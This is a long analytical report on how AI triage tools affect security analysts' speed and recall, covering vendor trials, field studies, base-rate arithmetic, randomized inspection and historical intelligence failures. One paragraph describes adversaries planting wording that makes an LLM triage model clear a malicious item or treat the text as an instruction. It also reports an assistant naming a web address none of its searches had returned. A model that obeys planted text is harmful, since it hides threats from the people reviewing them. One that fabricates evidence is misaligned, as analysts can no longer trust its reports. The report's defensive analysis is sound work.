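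The trial randomly divided 167 professional analysts from outside the company into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. The 52 people in the control group received their emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. For the 56 in the "aware" group, the emails that the agent had flagged as malicious came first, and every email came with the agent's verdict and explanation. The 59 in the "blind" group got the same order, but no verdicts and no hint that software had sorted the queue. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a correctly identified malicious email earned four times as many points as a correctly identified harmless one.

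The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly. This left no mistakes for the analysts to react to, so Bono planted some. He changed the verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached an explanation that the agent had written for a similar harmless email, and he did the reverse to create false alarms. Each queue then contained:

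- four malicious emails that the agent had flagged
- one harmless email with a planted "malicious" verdict
- 19 harmless emails that the agent had cleared
- one malicious email with a planted "harmless" verdict

The agent's apparent precision and recall were therefore both 80%. Bono says this is close to Microsoft's measurements on large samples. He told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct.

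The headline result is that aware analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Nobody in the trial worked at that rate. In Microsoft's product, the agent closes the emails it considers harmless and analysts read only the rest, but all the participants read their full queues. Bono calculated how productive the aware group would have been if its members had read only the flagged emails. He used these two formulas:

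control rate = share of emails that are malicious × share of those that analysts recognise ÷ average time per email

aware rate = agent's precision × share of correctly flagged emails that analysts confirm ÷ average time per flagged email

The gain is the second rate divided by the first. It depends heavily on how common malicious emails are and how accurate the agent is.

| Malicious share of all emails | Agent's precision | Gain | Part of the gain from not reading cleared emails |
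|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

The 6.5-fold gain is for an agent that makes no mistakes. Such an agent would raise the malicious share of the emails analysts read from 11.8% to 100%, an 8.5-fold increase. The gain would also have been 8.5-fold if the analysts had matched the control group's speed and accuracy. They confirmed slightly more of the malicious emails but took longer over each one, which reduced the gain to 6.5-fold.

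Bono separated the two sources of the gain by repeating the calculation for the blind group, which had the sorted queue but no verdicts. The verdicts and explanations accounted for only 17% of the gain in the headline case. When the aware group read the whole queue, its total time did not differ significantly from the control group's. Its members spent 53% more time on each malicious email, so the agent mainly changed how they divided their time.

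The second formula also leaves out the agent's recall. Suppose a more cautious version flagged only half of the malicious emails and closed the rest. Its precision could still be 100%, and analysts would still find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, provided they were as quick and accurate with the ones it flagged. But they would run out of flagged emails sooner, and the office would miss half of the attacks. A report that gives finds per minute therefore needs to give recall too.

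The paper reports recall separately. The control group found 79% of malicious emails. If the agent had closed everything it cleared, the aware group would have found 88% with the faultless agent and 70% with the planted errors. After an adjustment for the analysts' experience, the loss with the planted errors was 4 percentage points and not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the productivity gains "imply no protection costs". The trial was too small to support that conclusion. One of its research questions was whether recall would stay within a narrow band, for example 3 points either side of manual work, and the estimated loss is larger than that.

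### The emails that the agent cleared

The aware analysts trusted the agent's harmless verdicts much more than its malicious ones. When it wrongly cleared a malicious email, they missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. The same trust helped them with emails that really were harmless, 86% of which they judged correctly, compared with 65% in the control group. They did not simply accept its malicious verdicts. When it wrongly flagged a harmless email, they judged it malicious 54% of the time, compared with 48% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance.

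Bono takes this as support for closing the cleared emails without review. If analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway, he argues, having them read these emails takes time and adds little protection. But the aware analysts still caught 54% of the planted misses, and without review they would have caught none. The table applies the trial's percentages to 100 malicious emails, of which the agent flags 80 and wrongly clears 20.

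| Procedure | Malicious emails found |
|---|---|
| Analysts read everything without the agent | 79 |
| Analysts read only what the agent flags | 70 |
| Analysts read everything and see all verdicts | 81 |
| Analysts read everything but see no verdict on cleared emails | 87 |

The last row is an extrapolation for blind review, in which analysts reread the cleared emails without knowing that the agent had cleared them. It assumes they would catch 83% of the wrongly cleared emails, as the control group did. Blind review would then find 17 more malicious emails than no review, while review with the verdicts visible finds 11 more than no review. The trial shows that seeing a harmless verdict makes analysts less careful, which is at least as much a reason to hide the verdict as to stop the review.

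However, review takes a lot of analysts' time. Each queue had 20 cleared emails, one of them malicious, so aware analysts would read about 37 cleared emails for each extra malicious one they caught. An office that screens threats of violence might consider that worthwhile, but a company might reasonably decide against it for ordinary phishing. The amount of reading per catch rises steeply as important items become rarer. In the invented office with 100,000 items a day, two of the 99,500 items that the tool did not pass on mattered, so even analysts who never made a mistake would have to read almost 50,000 items to find each one. That workload makes Bono's advice against full review sound for such a queue, but his evidence does not show that human review adds nothing.

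The evidence for the 46% figure is also thin. Each aware analyst saw one planted miss, so the figure means about 26 of 56 people, and all the malicious emails in the trial came from a pool of 11. The planted miss always came after the five flagged emails in the aware group's queue but could come anywhere in the control group's, so some of the difference may be due to position or tiredness. The blind group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but without the verdicts. Its miss rate would help show whether order mattered, but the paper does not report it.

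The planted misses may also have been too easy to spot, because Bono made them from emails that the agent had correctly recognised as malicious. An email that deceives the agent might deceive a person for the same reasons, so review might recover fewer misses than the table suggests. These doubts apply to the trial's estimate of the value of review, and resolving them would require a test with the agent's genuine mistakes. The trial is also a vendor's study of its own product, so somebody else should replicate it.

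### Live use in two organisations

Trials like Bono's control the alert queue and the timing, which a working SOC rarely can. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* gives figures for the Companion, the assistant that gathers evidence and drafts reports in a university SOC. Two of its designers, both doctoral students, worked there as entry-level analysts for about fourteen months. They noticed that they spent little of a shift judging alerts and most of it copying values from one system, pasting them into the next and waiting. The Companion checks the reputation of an outside address, finds which campus machine contacted it and traces that machine to its owner. It has read-only access to the SOC's systems.

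Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets (the SOC's records of alerts to resolve) between late April and the end of July 2026. Three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the Companion | Own estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | about 15 minutes, up to an hour if novel |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

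*It is Not Yet Another Tool* puts the saving at 30 to 50%. The measured times include interruptions, so the real working times were probably shorter. But the comparison figures are the analysts' own estimates from interviews, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion. Analyst A5's median time is longer than A5's estimate for a routine ticket, so any saving for A5 depends on how many of the 19 tickets were complex.

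In an earlier test, the same team used a stopwatch to time two embedded researchers as they processed eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the Companion. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, presented in February 2026) reports that the Companion cut the time by about 40%. The order made a large difference. On the four tickets the researchers first did by hand, the Companion saved 56% of the total time, partly because they already knew the answer. On the four where they used the Companion first, it saved 4%, and one of those tickets took longer with it than by hand.

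A fairer comparison uses only the first attempt at each ticket. Those attempts took an average of 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 minutes with the Companion, a saving of 37%. This removes the advantage of familiarity, but the two averages come from different sets of four tickets, and the people who built the tool did the timing. Together with the later estimates, the result makes a saving of about a third plausible for routine tickets in this SOC.

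The analysts accepted the Companion's evidence more readily than its judgement. They reused at least part of its text on 91% of the tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. In 34 of the 36 cases where the verdicts differed, the analyst chose the less alarming one. Many of these changes were sensible. Fifteen of the alerts that the Companion called uncertain came from one pattern of encrypted traffic, which the analysts knew students often created on their own devices. But nobody independently checked the closed tickets, so the study could not show whether the faster work included threats that the analysts wrongly played down.

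A ten-month trial at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, involved a more limited tool, the language model GPT-4. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to the model between May 2023 and March 2024. Most of the researchers work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The analysts used the model as a reference work and an editor. In 31% of the queries they asked about computer commands, usually what a command in an alert would do. In another 22% they asked it to write or improve text, and 11% concerned code.

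According to CSIRO (2025), analysts asked for a direct answer, such as "is this malicious?", in only 4% of requests. CSIRO interprets this as a sign that analysts prefer evidence to verdicts. That may be true, but the set-up also discouraged such requests. The model had no access to eSentire's systems, and company rules forbade analysts to give it confidential data. It often lacked the facts needed for a verdict, so analysts had to make the judgement themselves, whatever their preference.

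Singh and colleagues studied what analysts did with the model and give no figure for time saved. The volume of use suggests a modest effect. By early 2024 the analysts were sending a little over 30 queries a day in total. If each query saved five minutes, which is only a guess, the total saving would be about two and a half hours a day. Use was also uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, ten others used the model moderately, and the remaining 34 used it little.

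### When the savings shrink or disappear

A draft saves time only if checking it takes less time than writing it. The Companion's first version reported its lookup results as text. The results were correct, but the analysts would not rely on them, and one repeated every query by hand. They had reason to be careful, because a language model can invent a result that looks real. The Companion once named a suspicious web address that none of its searches had returned, and the analyst discovered this by asking where the address came from.

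The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted, which the language model could not fabricate. In the month before this change, analysts had used the Companion on only three tickets. In the last four weeks for which the study reports usage, they used it on 48% of the SOC's tickets. The screenshots are a likely cause, because the analysts had refused to accept unsupported text, but other things also changed over the summer, including the layout of the reports.

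More help from an AI assistant can also produce worse results than less help. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that directs analysts to the relevant features of a network alert. With one round of guidance, participants took an average of 142 seconds per alert instead of 187, and their accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%. With an iterative version of the assistant, they took 183 seconds and their accuracy was again 65.4%. Each percentage corresponds to 13 people judging four alerts each, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a longer exchange with an assistant is worth the extra time.

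The mix of items also limits the savings. Bono's estimated gain falls from 6.5 times to between 2.0 and 2.6 times when 30% of the emails are malicious, because the filter has fewer harmless ones to remove. An office that already filters its queue with good rules would gain less from another filter than an office that starts with raw alerts. Savings also shrink if people re-read what the tool closed, and in Bono's figures they shrink a great deal if people re-read all of it.

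Time saved on one ticket does not necessarily mean fewer hours of work. A2 said the Companion "makes time for going more in depth on the ticket". In an intelligence office with a permanent backlog, managers would probably have analysts use the time to read further down the queue. Either use could help analysts find more of the items that matter, but neither would reduce their workload.

None of these trials or field studies took place in an intelligence agency. The tools may also speed up routine lookups there, such as tracing a phone number through several databases, but checking their output will probably take longer. A SOC analyst can confirm an address's reputation by glancing at a screenshot, but a linguist who doubts the machine summary of a twenty-minute intercepted call may have to listen to the whole call, in which case the summary saves her no time.

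## Why can an accurate filter still lose important signals?

Triage tools save analysts time mostly by leaving items unread, so an important item among them is lost unless something later prompts an analyst to look for it. A highly accurate tool can still lose such items, because accuracy is the share of all items classified correctly and almost all items are harmless. In the invented office, where 10 of the 100,000 items received each day matter, a program that closed everything would be 99.99% accurate and would lose all 10.

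An accurate filter can still lose important items for four main reasons. Important items are rare and analysts have little time to read, filters often score each item separately, they learn from past cases, and adversaries can work out what nobody reads.

### Rare items and limited reading time

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses a medical test to explain the effect of rarity. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, it correctly flags 99 of the 100 who are sick and wrongly flags 9,999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. The base-rate fallacy is to overlook how rare the disease is and treat a positive result as 99% certain.

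Axelsson applies this arithmetic to a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Suppose a detector catches both. If it wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about 100, and only 2% of its alarms are real. He concludes that a detector's usefulness is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises intrusions.

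Real queues can be just as lopsided. The earlier figure of about 0.01% true attacks in a large SOC comes from measurements in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). That SOC received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026, *The Exclusion Ratchet*), so only about 2 to 13 a day corresponded to true attacks.

False alarms use up reading time, and an office that runs out of reading time has to give up recall. Suppose the invented office installs a filter that passes 90% of the items that matter and 1% of those that do not. It passes 9 important items and about 1,000 harmless ones. The analysts can read only 500, so the office raises the threshold, and suppose recall falls to 80%. Analysts also make mistakes. If they recognise 75% of the important items they read, the day goes like this:

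| Stage | All items | Items that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive at the office | 100,000 | 10 |
| Would pass at the original threshold | 1,009 | 9 |
| Pass at the higher threshold | 500 | 8 |
| Analysts read and recognise | – | 6 |

The office finds 6 of the 10, which follows from a simple product:

total recall = share of important items that the filter passes × share of those that analysts recognise

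If the filter passes 80% of important items and analysts recognise 75% of those, together they find 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. Better training might help analysts recognise more, but even perfect analysts would find only 80%, because they never see the items the filter removes. Software placed after the filter can't recover those items either. A second tool that removed more false positives but kept only 90% of the remaining important items would lower total recall to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 54%, unless the shorter list made the analysts more accurate.

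Ranking does not avoid the loss if the queue never empties. Suppose the office keeps the original threshold and ranks the 1,009 items. Analysts read the top 500, and 509 remain. Another 1,009 arrive the next morning, and about 500 of those outrank the leftovers. After thirty days the backlog contains about 15,000 items. The ninth important item is among them, and its low rank has the same effect as deletion unless someone searches for it.

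*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured a similar loss in a chain of tools. In two-day test runs, the earlier stages detected 39 attack cases, a recall of 53%. An LLM then read each alert along with up to 25 of the events behind it and facts such as the person's role and usual working hours. It cut false positives from 32.7 a day to about 3, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts where the material it read included part of an attack. This left 12 to 17 of the 39 cases without an alert, and recall fell to between 30% and 37%.

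The model closed those alerts because it misjudged them. About half of the 114 alerts in the scored part of the test showed an attack, so a lack of reading time did not force the closures. The test covers one system over a short period, so the size of the loss may not apply elsewhere.

Some tools lose much less. Wei and colleagues include AACT, the tool at Sophos, among earlier systems that reduce workloads with low false negative rates, and its reported rate is 1.36%. But AACT closed 61% of alerts and left 39% for analysts, so it could pass on the doubtful ones. The invented office can read only 0.5% of its items, so its filter has to reject many that look fairly suspicious.

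The share of discarded items that are harmless hardly changes when a filter gets worse. With a recall of 80%, 2 of the 99,500 discarded items matter, so 99.998% are harmless. With a recall of 20%, 8 matter, and 99.992% are still harmless. Axelsson calculates the equivalent figure for his network and finds "no cause for concern" in it. He is right about any single event, but an office that judged its filter by this figure could lose most of its important items without noticing.

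### Weak signals scored one at a time

A filter can also score every item correctly and still lose a threat, if the evidence is spread over several items. Suppose that one person in 100,000 poses a real threat and that an agency receives five reports about the same man. Each report is 8 times as likely to arise if he is a threat as if he is not. Every new report then multiplies the odds:

odds after a report = odds before it × 8

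The odds begin at 1 to 99,999. If the reports are independent, they combine as follows:

| Reports combined | Chance that he is a real threat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% |
| 2 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 24.7% |

A tool that scores the reports separately gives each a score of 0.008%. If the threshold is 0.1%, the tool discards all five, and no analyst learns that the agency holds evidence for a one-in-four chance of a threat. Grouping software cannot fix this if it runs after the filter. Even if the filter passed each of the five reports with a probability of 30%, the grouping software would receive four or more of them only about 3% of the time.

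The remedy is to score a person, machine or network of contacts, and to update that score with every new item, even if it looks harmless. The system has to keep low-scoring items until the related ones arrive. In a SOC, it may not have to keep them long. *SherAgent* (2026), which analysed 596 alerts, reports that most attacks ended within four hours, though a few lasted up to a month. The plots an intelligence agency looks for may develop over years.

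*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* examines the same difficulty for computer accounts. Hackers are such a small share of users that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting time. Waiting allows more evidence to collect but also gives a real intruder more time to act.

Combining reports reduces privacy, because the agency must store and link information about many harmless people. For example, a report would be 8 times as likely for a real threat if it occurred for 40% of real threats and 5% of harmless people. With five such kinds of report, the agency would hold at least one on about 22,600 of every 100,000 people. If it investigated everyone with three or more, it would look into about 116 harmless people and have roughly a one-in-three chance of including the real threat. To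 identify this smaller group, it would have to link the records of all 22,600.

The multiplication is also valid only if the reports are independent. If five informants repeat the same rumour, their reports count as one, and the true chance of a threat is still 0.008%. Software that treats the reports as independent would put it at 25%, about 3,000 times too high. If the reports overlap only partly, so that each one after the first makes the threat just 1.5 times likelier, all five together give 0.04%.

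False links can also arise when name matching merges reports about two people who share a name, or when one new backup program in a SOC sets off five detectors at once. An analyst can often spot a common source if the system records where each item came from, but she is much less likely to do so if it shows her only a high score for a person.

### Methods that the tool has not seen

A tool that learns from past cases recognises a new method only if the method resembles an old one in some way that the tool measures. Suppose 8 of the 10 important items are familiar and 2 are new, and the filter passes 95% of familiar items but only 20% of new ones. On average it passes 7.6 + 0.4 = 8 items, which gives the same 80% recall as before. If 5 of the 10 are new the following year, it passes an average of 4.75 + 1 = 5.75, and recall drops to about 58% even though nobody has changed the filter. A test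 that used only familiar cases would measure recall at 95% in both years.

Axelsson describes an early case of this, from an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Several detectors that used descriptions of known attacks were tested on attacks that were new to them, and their detection rates "fell sharply". False alarms did not rise in the same way. Axelsson suspects this was because the testers had changed the attacks but kept the ordinary traffic the same. In a real organisation, ordinary activity also changes, so a tool may miss new attacks and raise more false alarms at the same time.

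Some of the change is deliberate. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions of a program to public detection services and alter the code until no service flags it. A classifier trained only once therefore gets worse over time. Experts usually counter this by periodically labeling a selection of new samples and retraining the classifier on them.

That works only if the new samples reach an expert. When a filter wrongly closes an unfamiliar item, no analyst sees it to correct the mistake. If the system then records the item as harmless, the next version of the tool learns to close similar ones. An anomaly detector can send unfamiliar items to a person, but if 1% of the harmless items in the invented office were unfamiliar, the detector would give analysts about 1,000 more items to read each day, twice as many as they can manage.

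New items may be common. More than half of the alerts in the *SherAgent* sample were first-time occurrences, with no precedent to help with triage. A first occurrence may still be a well-known method of attack that is new only to that organisation. The sample also probably came from alerts that remained after filtering and the removal of duplicates, which would have taken out most of the repetitive ones. Even so, it suggests that a tool trained on an office's past decisions may have few relevant examples for many of the alerts that still need a person.

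Rules that people write also come to reflect past cases, because people adjust them after false alarms. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. When a rule raised too many false alarms, its maintainers often added an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a certain program or account. For example, one rule flags programs that read the part of Windows memory that holds passwords, and a single added line made it ignore a Windows program that had caused false alarms.

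The maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. An old exclusion may still be justified. But exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only ones in the collection for an attack technique as on rules that shared a technique with others, which suggests that maintainers did not review the riskier exclusions first. The data cover a shared collection of rules, and a SOC that uses them may add its own exclusions or remove existing ones.

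### Adversaries who learn the order

An attacker who knows about an exclusion can use it to hide. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that a program with no special privileges could meet 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file path by choosing the right file name. They also cite an experiment in which Uetz and colleagues evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules on a live company network.

Attackers can exploit a ranking in the same way. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) argues that tools which rank events by frequency work poorly against intruders who use ordinary system commands, because their actions have the same statistical pattern as legitimate work. Such an intruder can go unnoticed without defeating the detector, as long as his actions rank below the point where analysts stop reading.

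Analysts can plan for this using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on an opponent's choices. Suppose an attacker can choose between two attacks, one that triggers a type A alert and one that triggers a type B alert. If nobody inspects the alert, the first attack causes a loss of 10 and the second a loss of 4. The analyst has time to inspect only one type, and inspecting the right one always stops the attack. The attacker knows her plan but not which type she will inspect today.

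If she inspects type A with probability p, and type B otherwise, the expected losses are:

loss from attack A = 10 × (1 − p)

loss from attack B = 4 × p

The attacker picks whichever loss is larger, so she does best by making the two equal. They are equal when p = 5/7, and each is then about 2.9.

| Inspection plan | Loss from attack A | Loss from attack B | Loss when the attacker knows the plan |
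|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A or B by coin toss | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| A with probability 5/7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

If the defender always inspects the more serious alert, A, the attacker switches to B and the defender loses 4 every time. Tossing a coin is even worse, because it leaves the serious attack unguarded half the time. Random inspection helps only if the defender sets the probabilities according to the possible losses. Even the best random plan does worse than the fixed order against an attacker who does not know the plan and always tries attack A. The defender would then lose 2.9 on average, compared with nothing under the fixed order.

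*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) extends this reasoning to many alert types and a fixed budget of investigation time. In the model, investigators work through the types in order until the budget runs out, and they detect an attack if they reach any alert it caused. The attacker can work out the order by estimating the budget and the possible losses, or by obtaining the same software. The defender therefore chooses at random among several orders, with probabilities calculated to keep the expected loss low whichever attack the attacker prefers.

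The researchers applied the model to records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, whose software flags staff who open, for example, the file of a colleague, a neighbour or a patient with the same surname. In the departments they analysed, the software raised about 20,600 alerts per working day, divided into six types. If investigators could check 5,000 a day and always took the types in numerical order, they would not have reached the fourth type on any of the five days. For one of the 12 patients in the sample, improper access would trigger only that type, so a curious employee who knew the order could open that patient's file without risk of being investigated.

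Laszka and colleagues prove that finding the best mix of orders is computationally hard, and they offer a faster method that comes close to the best mix. Their experiments compare the two but do not measure how much either improves on a fixed order.

*Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* (Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of a real security problem. The researchers developed their scenario with experts from the US Air Force, whose networks generate millions of alerts a day. Automatic screening removes most of these, but thousands remain for a limited number of analysts. If the analysts inspected only alerts from the most valuable systems, an attacker who learned this could target the less valuable ones indefinitely without anyone inspecting the alerts. The proposed method therefore assigns alerts to analysts partly at random, allowing for each analyst's speed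 and expertise. The paper gives no evidence that the Air Force has adopted it.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) compared fixed and random inspection in simulations. Its software computes the attacker's best response to the defender's current plan, then the defender's best response to the attacker, adds both to the list of possible plans and repeats. One simulation used the intrusion detector Suricata on recorded network traffic. The software's plan performed 50% better than dividing inspections equally among alert types, and equal division did significantly better than Suricata's fixed priorities.

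The fixed order did so badly in the simulation because false alerts with top priority used up every inspection. Each half-hour brought about 91,800 false alerts, about 48,100 of them top priority, and in one set of tests analysts could inspect only 1,000 alerts. A password-guessing attack raised 1,230 alerts, all second priority, so analysts would have inspected none of them. Dividing the inspections equally among the seven alert types would give each type about 143. If analysts then picked alerts at random within each type, they would almost certainly find the password attack. An attacker who expected this could switch to Heartbleed, an attack on encryption software that raised only 14 alerts. Analysts would find that attack about 37% of the time.

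Results were less clear in a second simulation, of credit card fraud. The learned plan usually beat the alternatives by at least 25%, and two earlier game-theoretic methods sometimes did worse than equal division because they planned for one period at a time. But against an attacker who simply went for the largest gains, one of those methods beat the learned plan by 8 to 13%. How much random inspection helps therefore depends on how well the adversary adapts.

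Laszka et al. and Tong et al. overstate what inspection achieves by assuming that an analyst who inspects an alert always recognises the attack. Schlenker et al. allow for analysts who miss some attacks. In their main results, all three papers assume that the attacker knows the defender's full plan. Few adversaries of an intelligence agency will know its thresholds, but they can guess that it reads messages from known suspects first and use someone unknown instead. The basic argument for some unpredictability holds even if adversaries can only make that guess, but calculating the exact probabilities requires estimates of losses that an agency may not have.

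Random inspection may also deter misuse. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models would-be violators who weigh the gain from misusing a database against the chance and consequences of getting caught, and some decide not to try. The threat of inspection probably deters an employee with a career to lose more than it deters a foreign spy.

LLM triage gives adversaries another way to evade detection, because the model reads text they may have written. An adversary who expects a model to judge a message or log entry can include wording meant to make it look harmless, or wording the model may treat as an instruction. Ndichu and colleagues recommend that evaluations of LLM tools test their resistance to such text. The risk is greatest where the model can close an item without further checks, because a successful deception then also keeps the item from people who might have noticed the deception.

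### The comparison with an overloaded human queue

Despite the losses described above, an office can still find more important items with a filter than without one. Analysts who read only the first 500 of 100,000 items to arrive, and recognised 75% of the important ones among them, would have a total recall of 0.375%, compared with 60% in the filtered example. The rules that offices used before they had software would do better. If those rules brought 30% of the important items to the analysts' desks, total recall would be about 23%, which is less than half the 60% reached with the filter.

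Analysts in an overloaded office also act as a filter. According to Ndichu and colleagues, overworked SOC analysts skim by severity and rely too heavily on their tools' severity scores. They therefore miss attacks that a tool has rated as minor, much as an automatic filter would.

The evidence that false alarms make people miss real ones is less settled. Axelsson expected operators to ignore a detector almost completely once half its alarms were false, but he based this on research in power stations, mills and similar plants, because nobody had yet tested it in computer security. In a later experiment, Layman and Roden found no significant fall in the share of true alarms that people caught, though the sessions were short. The number of items is a stronger reason to filter, because even an analyst who never tires can read only a small part of 100,000 items.

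Random selection has one advantage over a filter because it does not miss the same kind of item every day. If an adversary uses a method that the filter always scores below the threshold, analysts will never see it, even if he uses it 100 times. If they instead read 500 items a day at random, each attempt has a 0.375% chance of discovery, and they have about a 31% chance of catching at least one in 100 attempts. However, they would do far worse on the methods that the filter recognises. An office can combine the two approaches by using the filter to select most of what its analysts read and reserving some of their time for random inspection, though they would then have to skip a few items that scored just above the threshold.

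## Have warnings been lost in triage before real attacks?

Official inquiries have traced real warnings from collection to the day of the attack. Four cases have a public record detailed enough to examine what the organisation had, what its software did with it, and what people did. In all four, the organisation held relevant items before the attack. None of the public accounts describes an automatic filter that gave the decisive item a low score and withheld it; they describe failures at other points.

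| Case | What the organisation had | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | 18 messages between the gunman and a radical cleric | Stored them without linking them | Read all 18, but referred only two to another office |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | A foreign warning and two travel alerts | Put the traveller on a list when he left the country, but did not match the misspelled alert | Did not open his record |
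| Target data breach, 2013 | Alarms about the thieves' software | Raised the alarms | Decided that they needed no immediate action |
| Manchester Arena bombing, 2017 | An old file and two new reports | Helped to pick him out of more than 20,000 former suspects | Planned to discuss him on a date that fell after the attack |

### Fort Hood: messages read one at a time

Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people and wounded 42 at the Fort Hood base in Texas on 5 November 2009. Between December 2008 and June 2009 he had sent 16 messages to Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical cleric in Yemen, and received two replies. The FBI was already collecting Aulaqi's correspondence. The final report of the Webster Commission (2012), led by a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, describes how the FBI handled these messages.

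An agent and an analyst in San Diego reviewed all 29,041 documents that the FBI acquired in the Aulaqi case between March 2008 and the shooting. They had 70 to 75 to read on an average working day, and sometimes more than 130. The agent spent about three hours a day on them, and the analyst spent about 40% of his time on the case.

This load was heavy but not impossible. If each man read 70 documents in three hours, he handled about 23 an hour, close to the rate of about 21.5 an hour for law students and other reviewers in a test that the Commission cites. The two men also read all 18 messages, whereas the backlog in the invented office would leave some unread. New documents mainly left the men without time to go back over old ones.

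Even when they read every document, trained reviewers identify only about 75% of the relevant ones, according to research cited by the Commission. This is also the rate assumed for the analysts in the invented office. The San Diego reviewers had no quality control, and nobody checked their decisions.

They also had little help from software. The FBI's DWS database stored the messages and let users search them, but until February 2009 it had no tool to connect a new message with earlier ones. The agent relied on memory and notes. The analyst kept a spreadsheet but left Hasan out because Hasan did not seem important to the investigation of Aulaqi.

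Hasan's second message shows how much the missing connection mattered. In his first, Hasan had asked about Muslims in the US military and about soldiers who had killed their comrades, and the agent marked it as a "Product of Interest". Two weeks later, Hasan wrote about Iran and Muslim unity, and the agent marked that message as not of interest. Within a week of the second message, the agent searched the database for a reply from Aulaqi to the first and found the second. This time he read it alongside the first, and he included it in a referral to the FBI's Washington office.

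San Diego gave the referral routine priority and let Washington decide what to do. A supervisor in Washington took nearly 50 days to assign it, and the officer who received it did not start work for about another 90 days. He checked several databases but not DWS, because he did not know it existed. A search of DWS in late May could have shown him up to 14 more messages. He assumed San Diego would put anything important in the case file, and San Diego assumed he had searched DWS.

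The Washington office concluded that Hasan was not involved in terrorism. The San Diego office thought the assessment was inadequate but took no further action. The Washington supervisor later said, with the benefit of hindsight, that he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen all the messages.

Software that grouped messages by sender could have helped only if it grouped them reliably. After the shooting, the FBI added automatic links between emails. The Webster Commission found that these would have missed Hasan's first seven messages, because he sent them through a contact form on Aulaqi's website. When the Commission searched the full text of the database for Hasan's email address, it found only 9 of the 18 messages, though a search by participant found all of them.

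A written procedure might have helped as much as better software. In September 2009 FBI headquarters issued a list of minimum checks for terrorism assessments, including a search of DWS for the subject's emails. It took effect ten days after the shooting, and Washington had finished its assessment of Hasan months earlier. The Commission thought an earlier version could have changed the outcome of the assessment, because Hasan's repeated emails to a man who rarely answered might have prompted an interview.

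### Boston: an alert on a list

Tamerlan Tsarnaev and his brother Dzhokhar set off two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, killing three people and injuring about 260. Two years earlier, Russia's security service had written to the FBI, warning that Tamerlan had become radical and might join extremists in Russia. The FBI checked its records, interviewed him and his parents, found no link to terrorism and closed its assessment in June 2011. *The Road to Boston* (2014), a report by the majority staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, considers the assessment thorough and focuses on what happened to the alerts about Tamerlan's travel.

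During the assessment, a border officer on the FBI's Boston task force placed an alert on Tsarnaev in TECS, a database that US border officers use to screen travellers. The officer asked to be notified of any foreign travel and for Tsarnaev to be examined further at the airport, which is known as secondary screening.

When Tsarnaev flew from New York to Moscow in January 2012, the software mostly worked as intended. It notified the officer in Boston a few days before the flight and put Tsarnaev on the list of departing travellers of interest for the day he flew. No record shows whether the officer passed the notification on to the FBI agent who had run the assessment. Officers at the airport did not review the files of everyone on the list, and nothing indicates that they opened Tsarnaev's.

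Border officials said they put the most dangerous travellers first. Tsarnaev ranked lower because of the code on his alert, because he was not on the No Fly list, and because Boston had sent no comment. The ranking did not take into account the request for secondary screening in his record. An officer would have had to open the file to learn that somebody had asked for it to be a priority. Of the four cases, this one is closest to the ranking failure in the invented office.

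By the time Tsarnaev returned in July, TECS held a second alert, which the CIA had placed in October 2011. Under this alert, officers were to detain him for secondary screening, but it spelled his surname "Tsarnayev" and gave his year of birth as 1987 instead of 1986. The committee reports that these errors prevented a match.

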